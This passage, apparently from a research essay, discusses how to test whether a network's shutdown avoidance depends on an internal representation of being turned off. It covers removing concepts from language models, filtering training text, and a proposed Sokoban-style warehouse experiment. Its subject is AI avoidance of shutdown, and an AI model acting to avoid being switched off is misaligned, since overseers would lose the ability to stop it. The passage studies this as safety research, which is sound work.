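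The hardest step with a language model is removing the representation. Ideas of stopping, ending, dying and losing power overlap, and the prompt keeps supplying the relevant facts, so the network may rebuild what the researchers took out. If the removal were incomplete, the result would look exactly like avoidance without representation. Filtering the training text has the same problem. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI, but their filtered model kept basic knowledge about AI systems, and its training text still included other writing about switches and machines. Removing everything that could teach a model that things can be turned off might leave too little text to train a capable one.

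Networks that were not trained on text avoid this problem. In the proposed warehouse experiment with a Sokoban-style network, researchers could look for a representation of the off-switch without first having to remove the influence of stories.
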